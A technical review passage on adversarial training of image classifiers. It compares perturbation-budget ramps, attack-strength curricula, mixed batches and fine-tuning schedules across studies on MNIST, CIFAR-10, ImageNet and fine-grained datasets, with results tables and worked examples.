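Liu and colleagues trained LeNet for 100 epochs at a target budget of 0.4. The linear ramp reached the target at epoch 50 and the cosine ramp at about epoch 61. Clean error fell from 1.56% with fixed-budget training to 1.06% with the linear ramp, and the cosine ramp did about as well.

Training with the linear ramp instead of a fixed budget raised robust accuracy under the PGD attack used in training from 91.4% to 93.3%. The ramp also did better under the gradient-free Square Attack, but accuracy was lower for both networks, at 80.4% with the fixed budget and 83.0% with the ramp. PGD had therefore overstated the robustness of both.

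These results use a learning rate at which fixed-budget training works. Ramping the budget made a larger difference when Liu and colleagues varied the learning rate. Both ramps produced good networks over a wider range of rates than a fixed budget did. They sped up training at low rates and prevented divergence at high ones.

A gentler start through learning-rate warm-up was no substitute for the budget ramp. With the budget fixed at 0.4 and the learning rate raised from zero over the first ten epochs, networks trained at a final rate of 0.0001 were less robust than the best ramped ones. At 0.0003 and 0.001, some of the five runs did well while others failed to converge. However, a ten-epoch warm-up is much shorter than a 50-epoch ramp, and longer warm-ups were not tested.

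The ramp's benefit was clearest in narrow networks. With four channels in the first layer and eight in the second, fixed-budget training failed to converge, while both ramps still produced competitive networks. The same happened at twice that width. Mądry and colleagues had seen very small MNIST networks become constant classifiers and linked this to a lack of capacity. At least some such networks evidently have enough capacity, but fixed-budget training can't reach the solution.

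### The ramp on CIFAR-10 and the effect of ensembling

The CIFAR-10 experiments used a budget of 8/255 and tested ResNet-18 and a VGG network, which stacks convolutional layers without shortcut connections. Liu and colleagues also tested a version they call periodic adversarial scheduling. It resets the learning rate and the budget after epochs 100 and 150, saves a network at the end of each period, and combines the predictions of all three networks.

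They also ran the periodic version with a fixed budget, so their results separate the effect of the rising budget from that of the ensemble. Robust accuracy in this table is the lowest of five averages, one for each attack.

| Network | Budget | Single network, clean | Single network, robust | Ensemble, clean | Ensemble, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG | Fixed | 71.8% | 41.4% | 71.7% | 43.4% |
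| | Cosine ramp | 74.9% | 41.1% | 76.1% | 44.2% |
| | Linear ramp | 76.4% | 41.6% | 78.1% | 44.4% |
| ResNet-18 | Fixed | 81.4% | 42.7% | 79.0% | 49.0% |
| | Cosine ramp | 81.6% | 43.8% | 80.1% | 49.5% |
| | Linear ramp | 81.5% | 44.3% | 79.7% | 49.3% |

For a single VGG network, the linear ramp reduced clean error from 28.3% to 23.6% and left robust error essentially unchanged. For ResNet-18, clean accuracy barely changed, but robust error fell by 1.1 points with the cosine ramp and 1.6 with the linear one. Both improvements are several times larger than the standard deviation between runs.

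In the periodic ResNet-18 result, robust accuracy rises from 42.7% to 49.5%, but the ramp adds only half a point of that gain. The other 6.3 points come from the resets and the ensemble, which also work with a fixed budget. The ensemble needs three forward passes per test image, and some of its gain may come from including a network saved at epoch 100, which had less time to overfit.

The theory does not explain why the ramp improved clean accuracy in one network and robust accuracy in the other. Networks without shortcuts are generally harder to train, so VGG may have benefited more from an easier start. Its lower average training budget could also have helped clean accuracy, although that alone would normally reduce robustness somewhat.

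### Making the attack easier without shrinking the budget

Training can start easy even with the full budget. In *SAT*, Sitawarin, Chakraborty and Wagner (2021) use that budget throughout but stop PGD early on images that have become too difficult. In their main version, P-SAT, difficulty is the highest probability of any wrong class minus the probability of the correct class. It runs from −1, when the network is fully confident in the correct class, to 1, when it is fully confident in a wrong one. The permitted difficulty starts at zero, the decision boundary, and rises to 1, where the limit no longer applies. A second version, H-SAT, limits an estimate of the sharpness instead.

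During CIFAR-10 training, sharpness measured with the perturbed images held fixed varied erratically until the learning rate was cut at epoch 40. After that, P-SAT had the lowest sharpness, followed by H-SAT and then standard PGD training. An easier start can therefore lead to a flatter region even though training ends with the full attack.

It is less clear that the flatness itself helped. Sitawarin and colleagues measured the gap between robust accuracy on training and test images, which was 2.42 points for standard training, 2.33 for P-SAT and 2.08 for H-SAT. They say this order matches the order of sharpness, but P-SAT had the flattest solution and H-SAT had the smallest gap. The difference between the gaps for P-SAT and standard training is also well within the margin of error.

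On MNIST at a budget of 0.45, standard PGD training again produced a constant classifier, with 11.2% accuracy, while P-SAT reached 97.9% clean accuracy and 58.5% under AutoAttack. Sitawarin and colleagues tried other optimisers, learning rates and random seeds with standard PGD training, but no combination worked at 0.35 or above. Liu and colleagues' fixed-budget LeNet did train at 0.4, so the budget at which training fails depends on the set-up.

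The results on colour images at large budgets add a further complication. Imagenette is a ten-class subset of ImageNet, and robust accuracy is again measured under AutoAttack.

| Dataset and budget | Standard, clean | Standard, robust | H-SAT, clean | H-SAT, robust | P-SAT, clean | P-SAT, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 16/255 | 63.7% | 23.8% | 64.3% | 23.2% | 67.0% | 22.4% |
| CIFAR-10, 24/255 | 41.7% | 15.2% | 49.9% | 13.4% | 52.6% | 12.2% |
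| Imagenette, 16/255 | 49.1% | 28.0% | 69.1% | 35.5% | 72.2% | 31.3% |
| Imagenette, 24/255 | 42.6% | 21.1% | 47.5% | 27.8% | 62.2% | 20.0% |

Standard training at a fixed 24/255 did not collapse here. The small residual network had 41.7% clean accuracy and some robustness at the full budget, whereas Ding and colleagues' wide network ended up almost constant. A budget of 24/255 makes collapse possible on CIFAR-10, but the architecture or the training settings must also contribute.

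On CIFAR-10, when training didn't collapse, the easier start raised clean accuracy and lowered robust accuracy, much as a slightly smaller budget would. On Imagenette, H-SAT improved both, with gains at 16/255 of 20 points in clean accuracy and 7.5 in robust accuracy. A weaker attack would normally raise clean accuracy but lower robust accuracy, so standard training had probably settled on a poor solution that the easier start avoided.

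## Training from scratch at ordinary budgets: residual networks and vision transformers

Adversarial training with a fixed budget usually works at 8/255 on CIFAR-10 or 4/255 on ImageNet, so ramping up the budget can only improve a network that would already be usable. Liu and colleagues found modest gains from ramping for ResNet-18 and VGG. In later tests, shorter ramps gave almost no gain for residual networks but a clear gain for a small vision transformer.

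### Residual networks

*Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training* (Pang, Yang and colleagues, 2020) tested training settings that researchers often choose without much comment. They trained two residual networks on CIFAR-10 for 110 epochs, using 10-step PGD with a perturbation budget of 8/255, and cut the learning rate at epochs 100 and 105. In some runs, the budget rose linearly from zero over the first 10, 15 or 20 epochs.

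| Network | Ramp | Clean accuracy | Under 10-step PGD | Under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | None | 82.52% | 53.58% | 48.51% |
| | 10 epochs | 82.64% | 53.65% | 48.44% |
| | 15 epochs | 82.75% | 53.27% | 48.17% |
| | 20 epochs | 82.78% | 53.62% | 48.48% |
| WideResNet-34-10 | None | 86.07% | 56.60% | 52.19% |
| | 10 epochs | 86.66% | 56.25% | 51.88% |
| | 15 epochs | 86.43% | 56.37% | 52.06% |
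| | 20 epochs | 86.73% | 55.65% | 51.70% |

Pang and colleagues call the ramp's effect limited and leave the ramp out of their recommended settings. All six ramped networks have slightly higher clean accuracy and slightly lower accuracy under AutoAttack than the baseline. A smaller average budget would produce this pattern (the average is 7.3/255 for the 20-epoch ramp), but the wide network also shows it when the learning rate ramps up and the budget stays fixed. More likely, the single baseline run happened to have slightly low clean accuracy and slightly high robustness.

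These ramps cover at most 18% of training, whereas Liu and colleagues' linear ramp covered half. Pang and colleagues also choose their checkpoint differently, reporting the one with the best accuracy under PGD. Their runs end ten epochs after the first learning-rate cut, which leaves little time for robust overfitting to lower accuracy. If Liu and colleagues' ramp helped partly by reducing that overfitting, that benefit would mostly disappear in Pang and colleagues' setup. Using a ramp that covers half of training in the same setup would test this.

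Other settings mattered far more than the ramp. The published methods that Pang and colleagues surveyed used values from 0.0001 to 0.0005 for weight decay, a penalty that keeps the network's weights small. Over that range, the wide network's accuracy under AutoAttack rose from 46.43% to 52.19%, a gain more than ten times as large as the largest change from a budget ramp. Comparing one paper's ramped network with another's fixed-budget network is therefore weak evidence about the ramp unless both used the same weight decay.

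### Vision transformers

Debenedetti, Sehwag and Mittal (2022), in *A Light Recipe to Train Robust Vision Transformers*, tried raising the perturbation budget gradually because their transformer struggled in the first few epochs. They used XCiT, a vision transformer whose attention compares feature channels instead of image patches. They trained the smallest version, XCiT-N12, which has 3 million parameters, on 100 classes of ImageNet at 4/255, using one-step FGSM with a random start rather than PGD. They tested it with AutoAttack's cross-entropy version of PGD, using 100 steps and five restarts.

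| Ramp | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 48.46% | 30.48% |
| 5 epochs | 52.04% | 32.86% |
| 10 epochs | 54.62% | 33.84% |
| 20 epochs | 56.10% | 34.88% |
| 30 epochs | 56.12% | 34.54% |

A 20-epoch ramp raised clean accuracy by 7.6 points and robust accuracy by 4.4 points. A smaller average perturbation budget might explain the gain in clean accuracy but would normally lower robust accuracy, so the easier start probably helped. A 5-epoch ramp produced more than half of the robust gain, and extending the ramp from 20 to 30 epochs brought no further improvement.

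The gain nearly vanished on the full ImageNet dataset. There Debenedetti and colleagues trained XCiT-S12, which has 26 million parameters, and added three changes to the usual transformer recipe one after another:

| Training | Clean accuracy | Under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| Usual recipe | 71.68% | 28.70% |
| + 10-epoch budget ramp | 71.98% | 29.36% |
| + light data augmentation | 71.70% | 38.78% |
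| + stronger weight decay | 72.34% | 41.78% |

Ramping up the perturbation budget added 0.66 points of robust accuracy, which is less than the sampling error of about 1.3 points either way on 5,000 test images. Light augmentation added 9.42 points. The usual recipe blends pairs of images, pastes patches of one image into another, applies random distortions and erases random areas. The light version keeps only crops, flips and small colour changes.

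Debenedetti and colleagues introduced the perturbation-budget ramp first in this sequence, so they tested its effect only alongside heavy augmentation. They kept the ramp in their final recipe but did not report results for that recipe without it. Their best network, a larger XCiT with 47.60% accuracy under AutoAttack, is therefore weak evidence for ramping the budget.

The ramp helped more when they doubled the perturbation budget to 8/255. Training XCiT-S12 on ImageNet with the usual recipe failed at that budget, so they added a ramp to get a working baseline. At 4/255, training ConvNeXt-T, a modern convolutional network, with heavy augmentation failed with or without a ramp. Its accuracy ended at 0.08%, about the level of random guessing among 1,000 classes. With light augmentation, stronger weight decay and a ramp, it reached 71.64% clean accuracy and 44.44% under AutoAttack.

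### Why the results might differ

Debenedetti and colleagues attribute the difference to the architecture. A convolutional layer applies the same small filter everywhere in the image, which builds in the assumptions that nearby pixels are related and that a pattern means the same thing wherever it appears. A transformer has to learn more of this from data. If large perturbations hide these regularities early in training, a transformer would benefit more from starting with small ones than a convolutional network would.

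This is plausible, but nobody has tested it by training both kinds of network under the same recipe, with and without a ramp. XCiT also has convolutional layers, both at the start and throughout, so it shares some of the built-in assumptions of convolutional networks. And the ConvNeXt-T failures show that a convolutional network can also have serious trouble in adversarial training.

Heavy augmentation might matter more than the architecture. It makes the images harder to classify even before the attack, and Pang and colleagues trained their residual networks without it. Bai and colleagues, whose work Debenedetti and colleagues build on, found that adversarial training of DeiT-S, another transformer, collapsed with full augmentation but succeeded when the augmentation grew stronger over the first ten epochs. That network reached 35.5% under AutoAttack, compared with 37.9% for Debenedetti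 and colleagues' recipe, which uses light augmentation throughout. Keeping the augmentation light therefore worked better than increasing it gradually, so a ramp might add little once the augmentation is light. Training XCiT-N12 with light augmentation and no ramp would test this, but that result is missing.

The training attacks also differ. A ramp starts training at small budgets, where FGSM perturbations are nearly worst-case. PGD training has less to gain from starting small. Debenedetti and colleagues saw strong label leaking when they trained with one step at 8/255, and switched to two steps to prevent it. They did not test whether the ramp reduced any milder label leaking at 4/255.

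The learning rate could also be involved. Debenedetti and colleagues trained DeiT-S with heavy augmentation and no budget ramp, and suggest that this worked because they raised the learning rate over ten epochs instead of Bai and colleagues' five. This is also a guess, but if it is right, the transformer needed gentler early updates rather than smaller perturbations.

Two other differences, in target budget and ramp length, explain little. The transformer had a smaller target budget, which should have made a ramp less useful. The ramps took a similar number of parameter updates: about 5,000 for 20 epochs on the ImageNet subset and 7,800 for 20 epochs on CIFAR-10.

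### Longer ramps and recent schedules

A longer period at a small budget may raise clean accuracy more on CIFAR-10. *Improving Adversarial Training using Vulnerability-Aware Perturbation Budget* (2024) trains at 4/255 until epoch 80, then gives each training image its own budget. Adding the first stage raised clean accuracy from 84.39% to 86.85% in one version of the method and from 83.09% to 86.02% in another. Accuracy under AutoAttack rose by 0.29 and 0.24 points, respectively.

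That is better than a smaller average budget would normally give, since robustness did not fall. However, the first stage also delayed the individual budgets, so the gain could come from applying them to a partly trained network. A run with the same first stage followed by a fixed budget of 8/255 would separate the two effects.

*Scaling Adversarial Training to Large Perturbation Bounds* trains at a quarter of the target budget for the first quarter of the epochs, then raises the budget linearly. The budget averages 53% of the target and reaches it only in the last epoch, when the learning rate is close to zero. According to the paper, the fixed budget builds robustness faster at first, and the later increase makes training more stable. The method's good results at 8/255 suggest that a long period at the target isn't essential, but it also changes the attack and the loss.

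In *Adversarial Training in Low-Label Regimes with Margin-Based Interpolation* (2024), the ramp sets only an upper limit on perturbation size, which rises linearly from 0 to 8/255 over a chosen number of epochs and then stays there. PGD finds a perturbed image within the limit, and an interpolation step then adjusts how far that image crosses the decision boundary, so perturbation sizes can differ within a batch. As with the individual budgets above, a gain for the whole method would not show how much the ramp contributed.

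### Making the attack stronger at a fixed budget

Early in a budget ramp, perturbations are both smaller and easier for the network to resist. A curriculum that keeps the budget fixed and strengthens the attack during training could show whether perturbation size itself matters.

Wang, Ma and colleagues (2019), in *On the Convergence and Robustness of Adversarial Training*, start from a measure of how well the attack has done its job. (They are a different group from the Wang and colleagues cited earlier.) Let $x'$ be the perturbed image and $g$ the gradient of the loss at $x'$. Their measure is

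$$c(x') = \epsilon\|g\|_1 - (x'-x)^\top g .$$

The first term is the largest increase in loss that any perturbation within the budget could produce if the loss were linear with slope $g$. The second is the increase that the current perturbation produces under the same assumption. Suppose the budget is 8 levels, the gradient is $(2, -3, 1)$ and the attack has changed three pixels by $(8, -8, 0)$. The terms are 48 and 40, so $c = 8$. Raising the third pixel by 8 levels would bring $c$ to zero if the gradient stayed the same.

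On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, a lower value of $c$ went with a higher loss and lower accuracy. But a low value does not guarantee a strong attack. If the gradient vanishes, $c$ is zero even if the attack has not raised the loss, and for a constant classifier it is always zero.

In PGD training, Wang and colleagues found much lower values of $c$ at epoch 10 than at epochs 60 and 100. They took this to mean that the network was overfitting to strong early attacks. To test the idea, they replaced PGD with full-budget FGSM for the first 20 of 120 epochs. The final network was more robust, and the share of late-training attacks with $c$ of at most 0.1 rose from under 30% to over 35%.

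Of these curricula, this one most clearly separates the effect of perturbation size from that of attack quality. FGSM moves nearly every pixel by the full budget, so the early perturbations were at least as large as PGD's and only the search was worse. At least some of the benefit of an easy start therefore doesn't depend on small perturbations. This fits Gupta and colleagues' finding that training can omit early attacks altogether without reducing robustness.

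Wang and colleagues' full method makes the change gradual. In epoch $t$, PGD stops working on an image once its $c$ falls to

$$c_t = \max\left(c_{\max} - \frac{t\,c_{\max}}{T'},\, 0\right),$$

where $c_{\max}$ is a typical value for a weak attack such as FGSM, and $T'$ is slightly less than the total number of epochs. If $c_{\max}$ were 0.5 and $T'$ were 100, PGD would stop at 0.4 in epoch 20 and at 0.1 in epoch 80. This version no longer isolates attack quality. PGD starts at the clean image and takes small steps, so an attack that stops early has usually moved the pixels less. The permitted budget is constant, but the perturbations still tend to grow during training.

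The same problem affects friendly adversarial training, the method of *Attacks Which Do Not Kill Training Make Adversarial Learning Stronger* (2020). Its rule is to stop PGD soon after the network misclassifies the image. *Improving Adversarial Robustness by Putting More Regularizations on Less Robust Samples* (2022) writes the number of steps for image $i$ as

$$t_i = \min\left(s_i + K,\; T\right),$$

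where $s_i$ is the first step at which the prediction is wrong, $K$ is a small number of extra steps and $T$ is the maximum. With $K = 2$ and $T = 10$, an image that the network misclassifies after three steps gets five. As the network becomes harder to fool, $s_i$ rises and the attack grows stronger without a fixed timetable. The aim is to avoid pushing images so far across the boundary that they end up among clean images of another class.

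Stopping early changes both the size and the quality of the perturbation. With $K = 0$, it can also increase the share of clean images, because an image that the network already misclassifies gets no attack steps.

Pang and colleagues tested this rule in both of their residual networks, raising $K$ by one at two points during training. ResNet-18's clean accuracy rose from 82.5% to between 85.7% and 86.6%, while its accuracy fell by less than a point under 10-step PGD and by 1.9 to 2.6 points under AutoAttack. The wide network gained 2.2 to 2.7 points of clean accuracy and lost 2.0 to 2.8 under AutoAttack. This trade of robustness for clean accuracy looks much like the effect of training at a smaller budget, and most of the drop in robustness would not have shown up in a test with PGD alone.

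### Combining a curriculum with mixed batches

*Curriculum Adversarial Training* (Cai, Du and colleagues, 2018) raises the number of PGD steps from zero to seven on CIFAR-10 while keeping the perturbation budget at 8/255. When validation accuracy under all the attacks so far has not improved for ten epochs, training moves to the next step count, resuming from the best checkpoint.

With $k$ steps, each step has size $\epsilon/k$. A one-step attack moves a pixel by the full 8 levels, while a four-step attack moves it 2 levels at a time. If the gradient changes sign before the last of the four steps, the pixel ends up only 4 levels from its original value. Adding steps therefore tends to make perturbations smaller, whereas a budget ramp makes them larger. After the initial clean stage, this curriculum improves the quality of the attack without increasing its size.

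But the networks lost accuracy under earlier attacks when they were trained on later ones. In one run on SVHN, a ResNet-50 reached almost 100% accuracy under six-step PGD, but its accuracy under that attack fell below 10% after training on nine-step PGD. Accuracy as high as the first figure suggests something like label leaking, especially as these attacks have no random start.

Cai and colleagues therefore mixed attacks of different strengths in each batch. When the curriculum reaches $l$ steps, the batch contains equal shares of images attacked with 0 (clean images), 1, 2 and so on up to $l$ steps, so the clean share falls from 100% at the start to 12.5% at seven steps. They also tried rounding every pixel of the test images to 4 bits (16 values). The table gives ResNet-50's accuracy on CIFAR-10 under the full set of attacks, which included PGD with up to 100 steps.

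| Training | Without rounding | With rounding |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PGD training | 45.39% | 46.27% |
| Curriculum only | 41.09% | 62.78% |
| Mixed batches only | 38.69% | 39.90% |
| Curriculum and mixed batches | 2.85% | 65.93% |

Without rounding, the curriculum and the mixed batches each reduced robustness by a few points, and together they removed almost all of it. The network trained with both still had 73.36% accuracy under attacks of up to seven steps, so it had learned to resist only the attacks used in training. A denser network, DenseNet-161, fell to 1.20% in the same way.

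The recovery with rounding is hard to believe. The rounding levels are about 16/255 apart, so a budget of 8/255 is just enough to move any pixel value to at least one neighbouring level. Rounding also has zero gradient almost everywhere, so gradient attacks fail unless the attacker works around it. DenseNet-161 with both techniques and rounding scored 69.27%, above the 66.1% that a much larger network from 2021 reached under AutoAttack. The most likely explanation is that the attacks were too weak against rounded images.

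Cai and colleagues' comparison is the closest published match to an experiment that crosses mixed batches with a budget ramp. Neither factor matches exactly, because their curriculum changes the number of attack steps and their mixed batches combine clean images with weak attacks. No study seems to have varied the clean share and the budget ramp independently under PGD. The collapse when Cai and colleagues combined the two techniques is a good reason not to assume that the separate effects are additive.

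Recent work on mixed training has changed other parts of the procedure. *Scaling Adversarial Training via Data Selection* (2025) runs PGD only on the most influential images in each batch and adds a weighted clean loss over the whole batch:

$$L = L_{\text{adv}} + \lambda L_{\text{clean}} .$$

This corresponds to an adversarial weight of $w = 1/(1+\lambda)$, regardless of how few images PGD perturbs. The objective combines selection with mixing and does not raise the perturbation budget during training.

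Interval bound propagation, the method of *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (2018), changes both the clean share and the budget during training but doesn't use PGD. It replaces each pixel with the interval of values the budget allows and calculates an interval for every later feature, which gives guaranteed limits on the class scores. The training loss is the clean loss, weighted by $\kappa$, plus the loss for the worst scores within those limits, weighted by $1-\kappa$. As training proceeds, $\kappa$ falls and the budget rises. The easy start matters more here than under PGD because the intervals can widen at every layer. For example, if the absolute weights into each unit add up to 10, an uncertainty of 0.03 becomes 30 after three layers. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, the network had 70.2% clean accuracy and 54.9% under PGD, with a guarantee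 for 50.0% of the test images. *Fast and Stable Interval Bounds Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (2019) modified the bounds but kept the same schedules for $\kappa$, the budget and the learning rate, so it doesn't separate their effects either. Budget ramps remain common in this kind of training. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026) begins with one epoch of clean images and, for CIFAR-10 at 2/255, spends 80 of its 160 epochs raising the budget.

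## Fine-tuning ordinary pretrained models with a budget ramp

Fine-tuning takes a network pretrained on a large dataset, replaces its final layer with one for a new task's classes, and continues training on that task's smaller dataset. Most public pretrained networks were trained only on clean images, so any robustness has to come from adversarial training during fine-tuning. Ngnawé and colleagues found that training with a fixed perturbation budget often fails in this setting, even at 4/255, and that a budget ramp usually prevents the failure.

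They fine-tuned all the parameters of six networks that had not been robustly pretrained, using five datasets. ResNet-50, ConvNeXt and the vision transformers ViT and Swin were pretrained to classify ImageNet photographs. The other two networks were versions of ConvNeXt and ViT trained with CLIP, which matches images to their captions. One dataset, Caltech256, has 257 classes of varied objects. The others require finer distinctions between 200 bird species (CUB), 120 dog breeds (Dogs), 196 car models (Cars) and 100 aircraft variants (Aircraft). Each run lasted 50 epochs, with a seven-step attack in training and a ten-step one in testing.

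### A late start on the new task

When Ngnawé and colleagues fine-tuned on clean images, accuracy rose from the first epoch. At a fixed budget of 4/255, clean accuracy on held-out images stayed below 5% until about epoch 10 on Caltech, about epoch 25 on Cars and after epoch 30 on Aircraft. Larger budgets lengthened this delay, and some runs never reached 5%. Runs with longer delays also had lower final accuracy, with a correlation above 0.9.

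The correlation doesn't prove that the delay itself does harm, because a difficult task could cause both a late start and a poor result. But a late start must do some harm in a run of fixed length. A network that starts learning at epoch 30 has only 20 epochs left, and it makes much smaller updates in them because the learning rate followed a cosine schedule. Ignoring the short warm-up, the rate would have fallen to about a third of its peak by epoch 30 and a tenth by epoch 40.

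When Swin was trained on Cars at a fixed 4/255, the loss on perturbed images hardly fell for the first 20 epochs, and the loss on clean images was almost equal to it. A nearly constant classifier would give this result, so Swin may have been close to one during the delay. In Liu and colleagues' one-parameter model, a larger budget slows the move away from a constant classifier.

A pretrained network starts with useful features, which should help, but Ngnawé and colleagues think large early perturbations distort those features before the network can use them for the new task. They also found that clean fine-tuning lowered the clean loss while raising the loss on perturbed images, so the two objectives initially conflict.

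### Rescued training and traded accuracy

Their remedy is the two-hinge schedule, with 12 clean epochs and a ramp that ends at epoch 37. They took both turning points from Swin on Aircraft, the hardest case in their early tests. Swin's accuracy there was close to its final value by epoch 11, and fixed-budget runs started learning at about epoch 37 on average. They used the same schedule for every network and dataset.

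These results at 4/255 show the range:

| Network and dataset | Fixed, clean | Fixed, robust | Ramp, clean | Ramp, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ConvNeXt, Cars | 2.8% | 1.6% | 90.9% | 74.1% |
| Swin, Aircraft | 7.7% | 4.8% | 73.8% | 32.0% |
| ResNet-50, Aircraft | 8.4% | 2.9% | 53.1% | 11.1% |
| Swin, Cars | 60.2% | 29.7% | 84.7% | 43.2% |
| Swin, Caltech | 80.0% | 57.2% | 85.4% | 56.4% |
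| Swin, Dogs | 61.9% | 26.9% | 72.7% | 24.3% |

On Aircraft, Swin had barely begun to learn the task at a fixed budget, and the ramp raised clean accuracy by 66 points and robust accuracy by 27. On Dogs, the fixed-budget network worked, and the ramp traded some robustness for clean accuracy, which rose by 10.8 points while robust accuracy fell by 2.6. Training at a fixed 3/255 might have had a similar effect, but Ngnawé and colleagues report only clean accuracy for their fixed budgets below 4/255.

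The same division holds across all 30 network-dataset combinations at 4/255. In the 17 where fixed-budget training left clean accuracy below 50%, the ramp raised both clean and robust accuracy. In the other 13, it always raised clean accuracy but lowered robust accuracy in nine. Swin on Cars is one of the four exceptions. Its 60.2% clean accuracy under fixed-budget training looked usable, but the ramp improved both clean and robust accuracy by a wide margin, so partial failures can be easy to overlook.

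In a control that chose each epoch's budget at random, Swin reached 83.5% clean and 55.5% robust accuracy on Caltech. The control achieved well over half of the ramp's gain in clean accuracy without any gradual increase, so a lower average budget could explain much of that gain. On Aircraft, random budgets gave only 30.1% clean and 7.9% robust accuracy, so the ramp's improvement there depended on starting with small perturbations.

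Convolutional networks needed the ramp as much as transformers did. ConvNeXt scored 7.6% clean accuracy on Aircraft at a fixed budget and 78.4% with the ramp, and ResNet-50 also improved greatly. Pang and colleagues found almost no benefit for residual networks trained from scratch, and Debenedetti and colleagues attributed the difference to architecture. But architecture can't be the whole explanation if residual networks do benefit during fine-tuning.

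At 8/255, fixed-budget training failed in most cases, and the ramp improved robust accuracy in 28 of 30. The ramp did not always make the networks very robust, though. On Dogs, average accuracy across the six networks rose from 20.0% to 59.0% on clean images but only from 5.7% to 8.6% under attack.

The large gains persist under AutoAttack, at least for Swin on Aircraft and Cars. The ramped networks' robust accuracy was at most 1.2 points lower under AutoAttack than under the ten-step attack. At 4/255, they kept 31.4% on Aircraft and 42.0% on Cars, compared with 3.3% and 29.9% after fixed-budget training. Ngnawé and colleagues did not run AutoAttack on Dogs or Caltech, where the differences in robustness are small enough that a stronger attack could matter more.

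Better tuning might have made the fixed-budget baseline stronger. Ngnawé and colleagues tuned the learning rate and weight decay for fixed-budget training only and reused them for the ramp, which should have favoured the fixed budget. But they limited each search to 30 minutes, while a full run took between 15 minutes and an hour. They judged settings by clean accuracy and dropped those with poor early results. If a run learns almost nothing for 25 epochs, its early results give little basis for choosing between settings.

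The baseline also varies between the paper's tables. For Swin on Cars at a fixed 8/255, clean accuracy is 13.2% in the main results and 6.5% in the ablation. Both results are failures, so the conclusion still holds, but differences of a few points may not be reliable.

### Moving the two turning points

Ngnawé and colleagues tested other schedules for Swin on Cars. In the schedules below, the clean phase ends at epoch $T_1$ and the budget reaches its target at epoch $T_2$. The average budget over the run is $1 - (T_1+T_2)/100$ times the target.

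| $T_1$ | $T_2$ | Average budget | Clean, 4/255 | Robust, 4/255 | Clean, 8/255 | Robust, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 100% | 60.2% | 31.9% | 6.5% | 3.2% |
| 0 | 12 | 88% | 67.7% | 40.2% | 36.2% | 10.5% |
| 12 | 12 | 76% | 1.9% | 1.4% | 1.3% | 1.3% |
| 0 | 30 | 70% | 78.4% | 44.7% | 63.3% | 21.8% |
| 5 | 25 | 70% | 81.1% | 48.6% | 74.8% | 26.0% |
| 12 | 30 | 58% | 83.0% | 47.3% | 78.1% | 26.6% |
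| 12 | 37 | 51% | 84.7% | 43.2% | 78.0% | 23.5% |
| 0 | 50 | 50% | 82.3% | 40.3% | 75.4% | 19.9% |
| 12 | 50 | 38% | 84.8% | 35.8% | 81.1% | 16.6% |
| 25 | 37 | 38% | 84.0% | 39.5% | 78.4% | 21.0% |

When training jumped from clean images to the full budget at epoch 12, the network's accuracy fell to near chance and did not recover in the remaining 38 epochs. Training at a fixed 4/255 from the start, however, reached 60.2%. A jump at epoch 25 also failed. After only five clean epochs, a jump to 4/255 still gave 64.2% clean accuracy, but a jump to 8/255 failed.

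This is surprising because Gupta and colleagues found that an abrupt switch from clean to PGD-perturbed images worked well on CIFAR-10. The pretrained networks may fail to recover because clean fine-tuning raises the loss on perturbed images, so the switch produces very large gradients that wipe out what the network has learned. But this would also happen to some extent on CIFAR-10, and nobody has tested the explanation.

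Several schedules have nearly the same average budget, so comparing them helps separate the effect of the ramp's shape from that of its average strength. At an average of 70%, five clean epochs followed by a steeper ramp gave higher clean and robust accuracy than a ramp that started in the first epoch, at both targets. The default schedule likewise beat the 50-epoch ramp on both measures at both targets, with both schedules averaging about 50%. The benefit of a short clean phase therefore seems to come from more than weaker training.

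Once the clean phase is in place, changing $T_2$ mostly trades clean accuracy against robust accuracy. With $T_1 = 12$ and a target of 4/255, lowering $T_2$ from 50 to 30 raised robust accuracy by 11.5 points and lowered clean accuracy by 1.8. The default of 37 was not the best choice for Cars, since reaching the target at epoch 30 added 4.1 points of robust accuracy at 4/255 and 3.1 at 8/255, with little or no loss of clean accuracy.

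An automatic version starts the ramp when accuracy on held-out clean images stops improving and ends it at epoch 50. It prevented the failures but produced less robust models than the default at every setting tested. Swin on Cars, for example, reached 84.2% clean and 38.4% robust accuracy at 4/255. Given the ablation, robustness is probably lower because the budget reaches its target only at the very end.

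### Expected robustness

Because the ramp sometimes lowers robust accuracy at the target, Ngnawé and colleagues also report the average accuracy over all budgets from zero to the target, which they call expected robustness:

$$\text{expected robustness} = \frac{1}{\epsilon_{\text{target}}}\int_0^{\epsilon_{\text{target}}} \text{Acc}(\epsilon)\,d\epsilon .$$

Here $\text{Acc}(\epsilon)$ is the accuracy under an attack with budget $\epsilon$, so $\text{Acc}(0)$ is clean accuracy. Accuracy is measured at budgets spaced 1/255 apart, and the points are joined with straight lines. For a target of 4/255, the average is half of the first value plus the three middle values plus half of the last, all divided by four.

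Suppose model A loses less accuracy as the budget grows, while model B is more accurate on clean images. Model C starts and ends at the same accuracies as B, but its accuracy drops faster in between.

| Model | 0 | 1/255 | 2/255 | 3/255 | 4/255 | Expected robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 56% | 52% | 46% | 40% | 51.0% |
| B | 80% | 70% | 58% | 45% | 30% | 57.0% |
| C | 80% | 60% | 44% | 36% | 30% | 48.8% |

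For model B the sum is $40 + 70 + 58 + 45 + 15 = 228$, and dividing by four gives 57%. B is 10 points worse than A at the target but 6 points better on expected robustness, because its lead at small budgets outweighs its deficit at large ones. C has the same clean and robust accuracy as B but ranks below A. In general, a model that is weaker at the target scores higher on expected robustness when the area between the two curves is larger where its curve is above the other model's than where it is below.

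If accuracy falls linearly as the perturbation grows, expected robustness is the midpoint of clean and robust accuracy. Ngnawé and colleagues' curves at 4/255 are close to linear. For Swin on Dogs with the ramp, the midpoint is 48.51% and the reported expected robustness is 48.50%. The midpoint and expected robustness differ by less than 3 points for every network in their main results at 4/255. The ramp had higher expected robustness in all 60 comparisons across both targets, but where robust accuracy at the target fell, this mostly means that clean accuracy rose by more than robust accuracy fell.

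Choosing B over A makes sense if the size of the perturbation is uncertain and every budget up to 4/255 is equally plausible. For instance, the designer might not know the attacker's limit. Ngnawé and colleagues also note that users can replace the equal weighting with one that fits their application.

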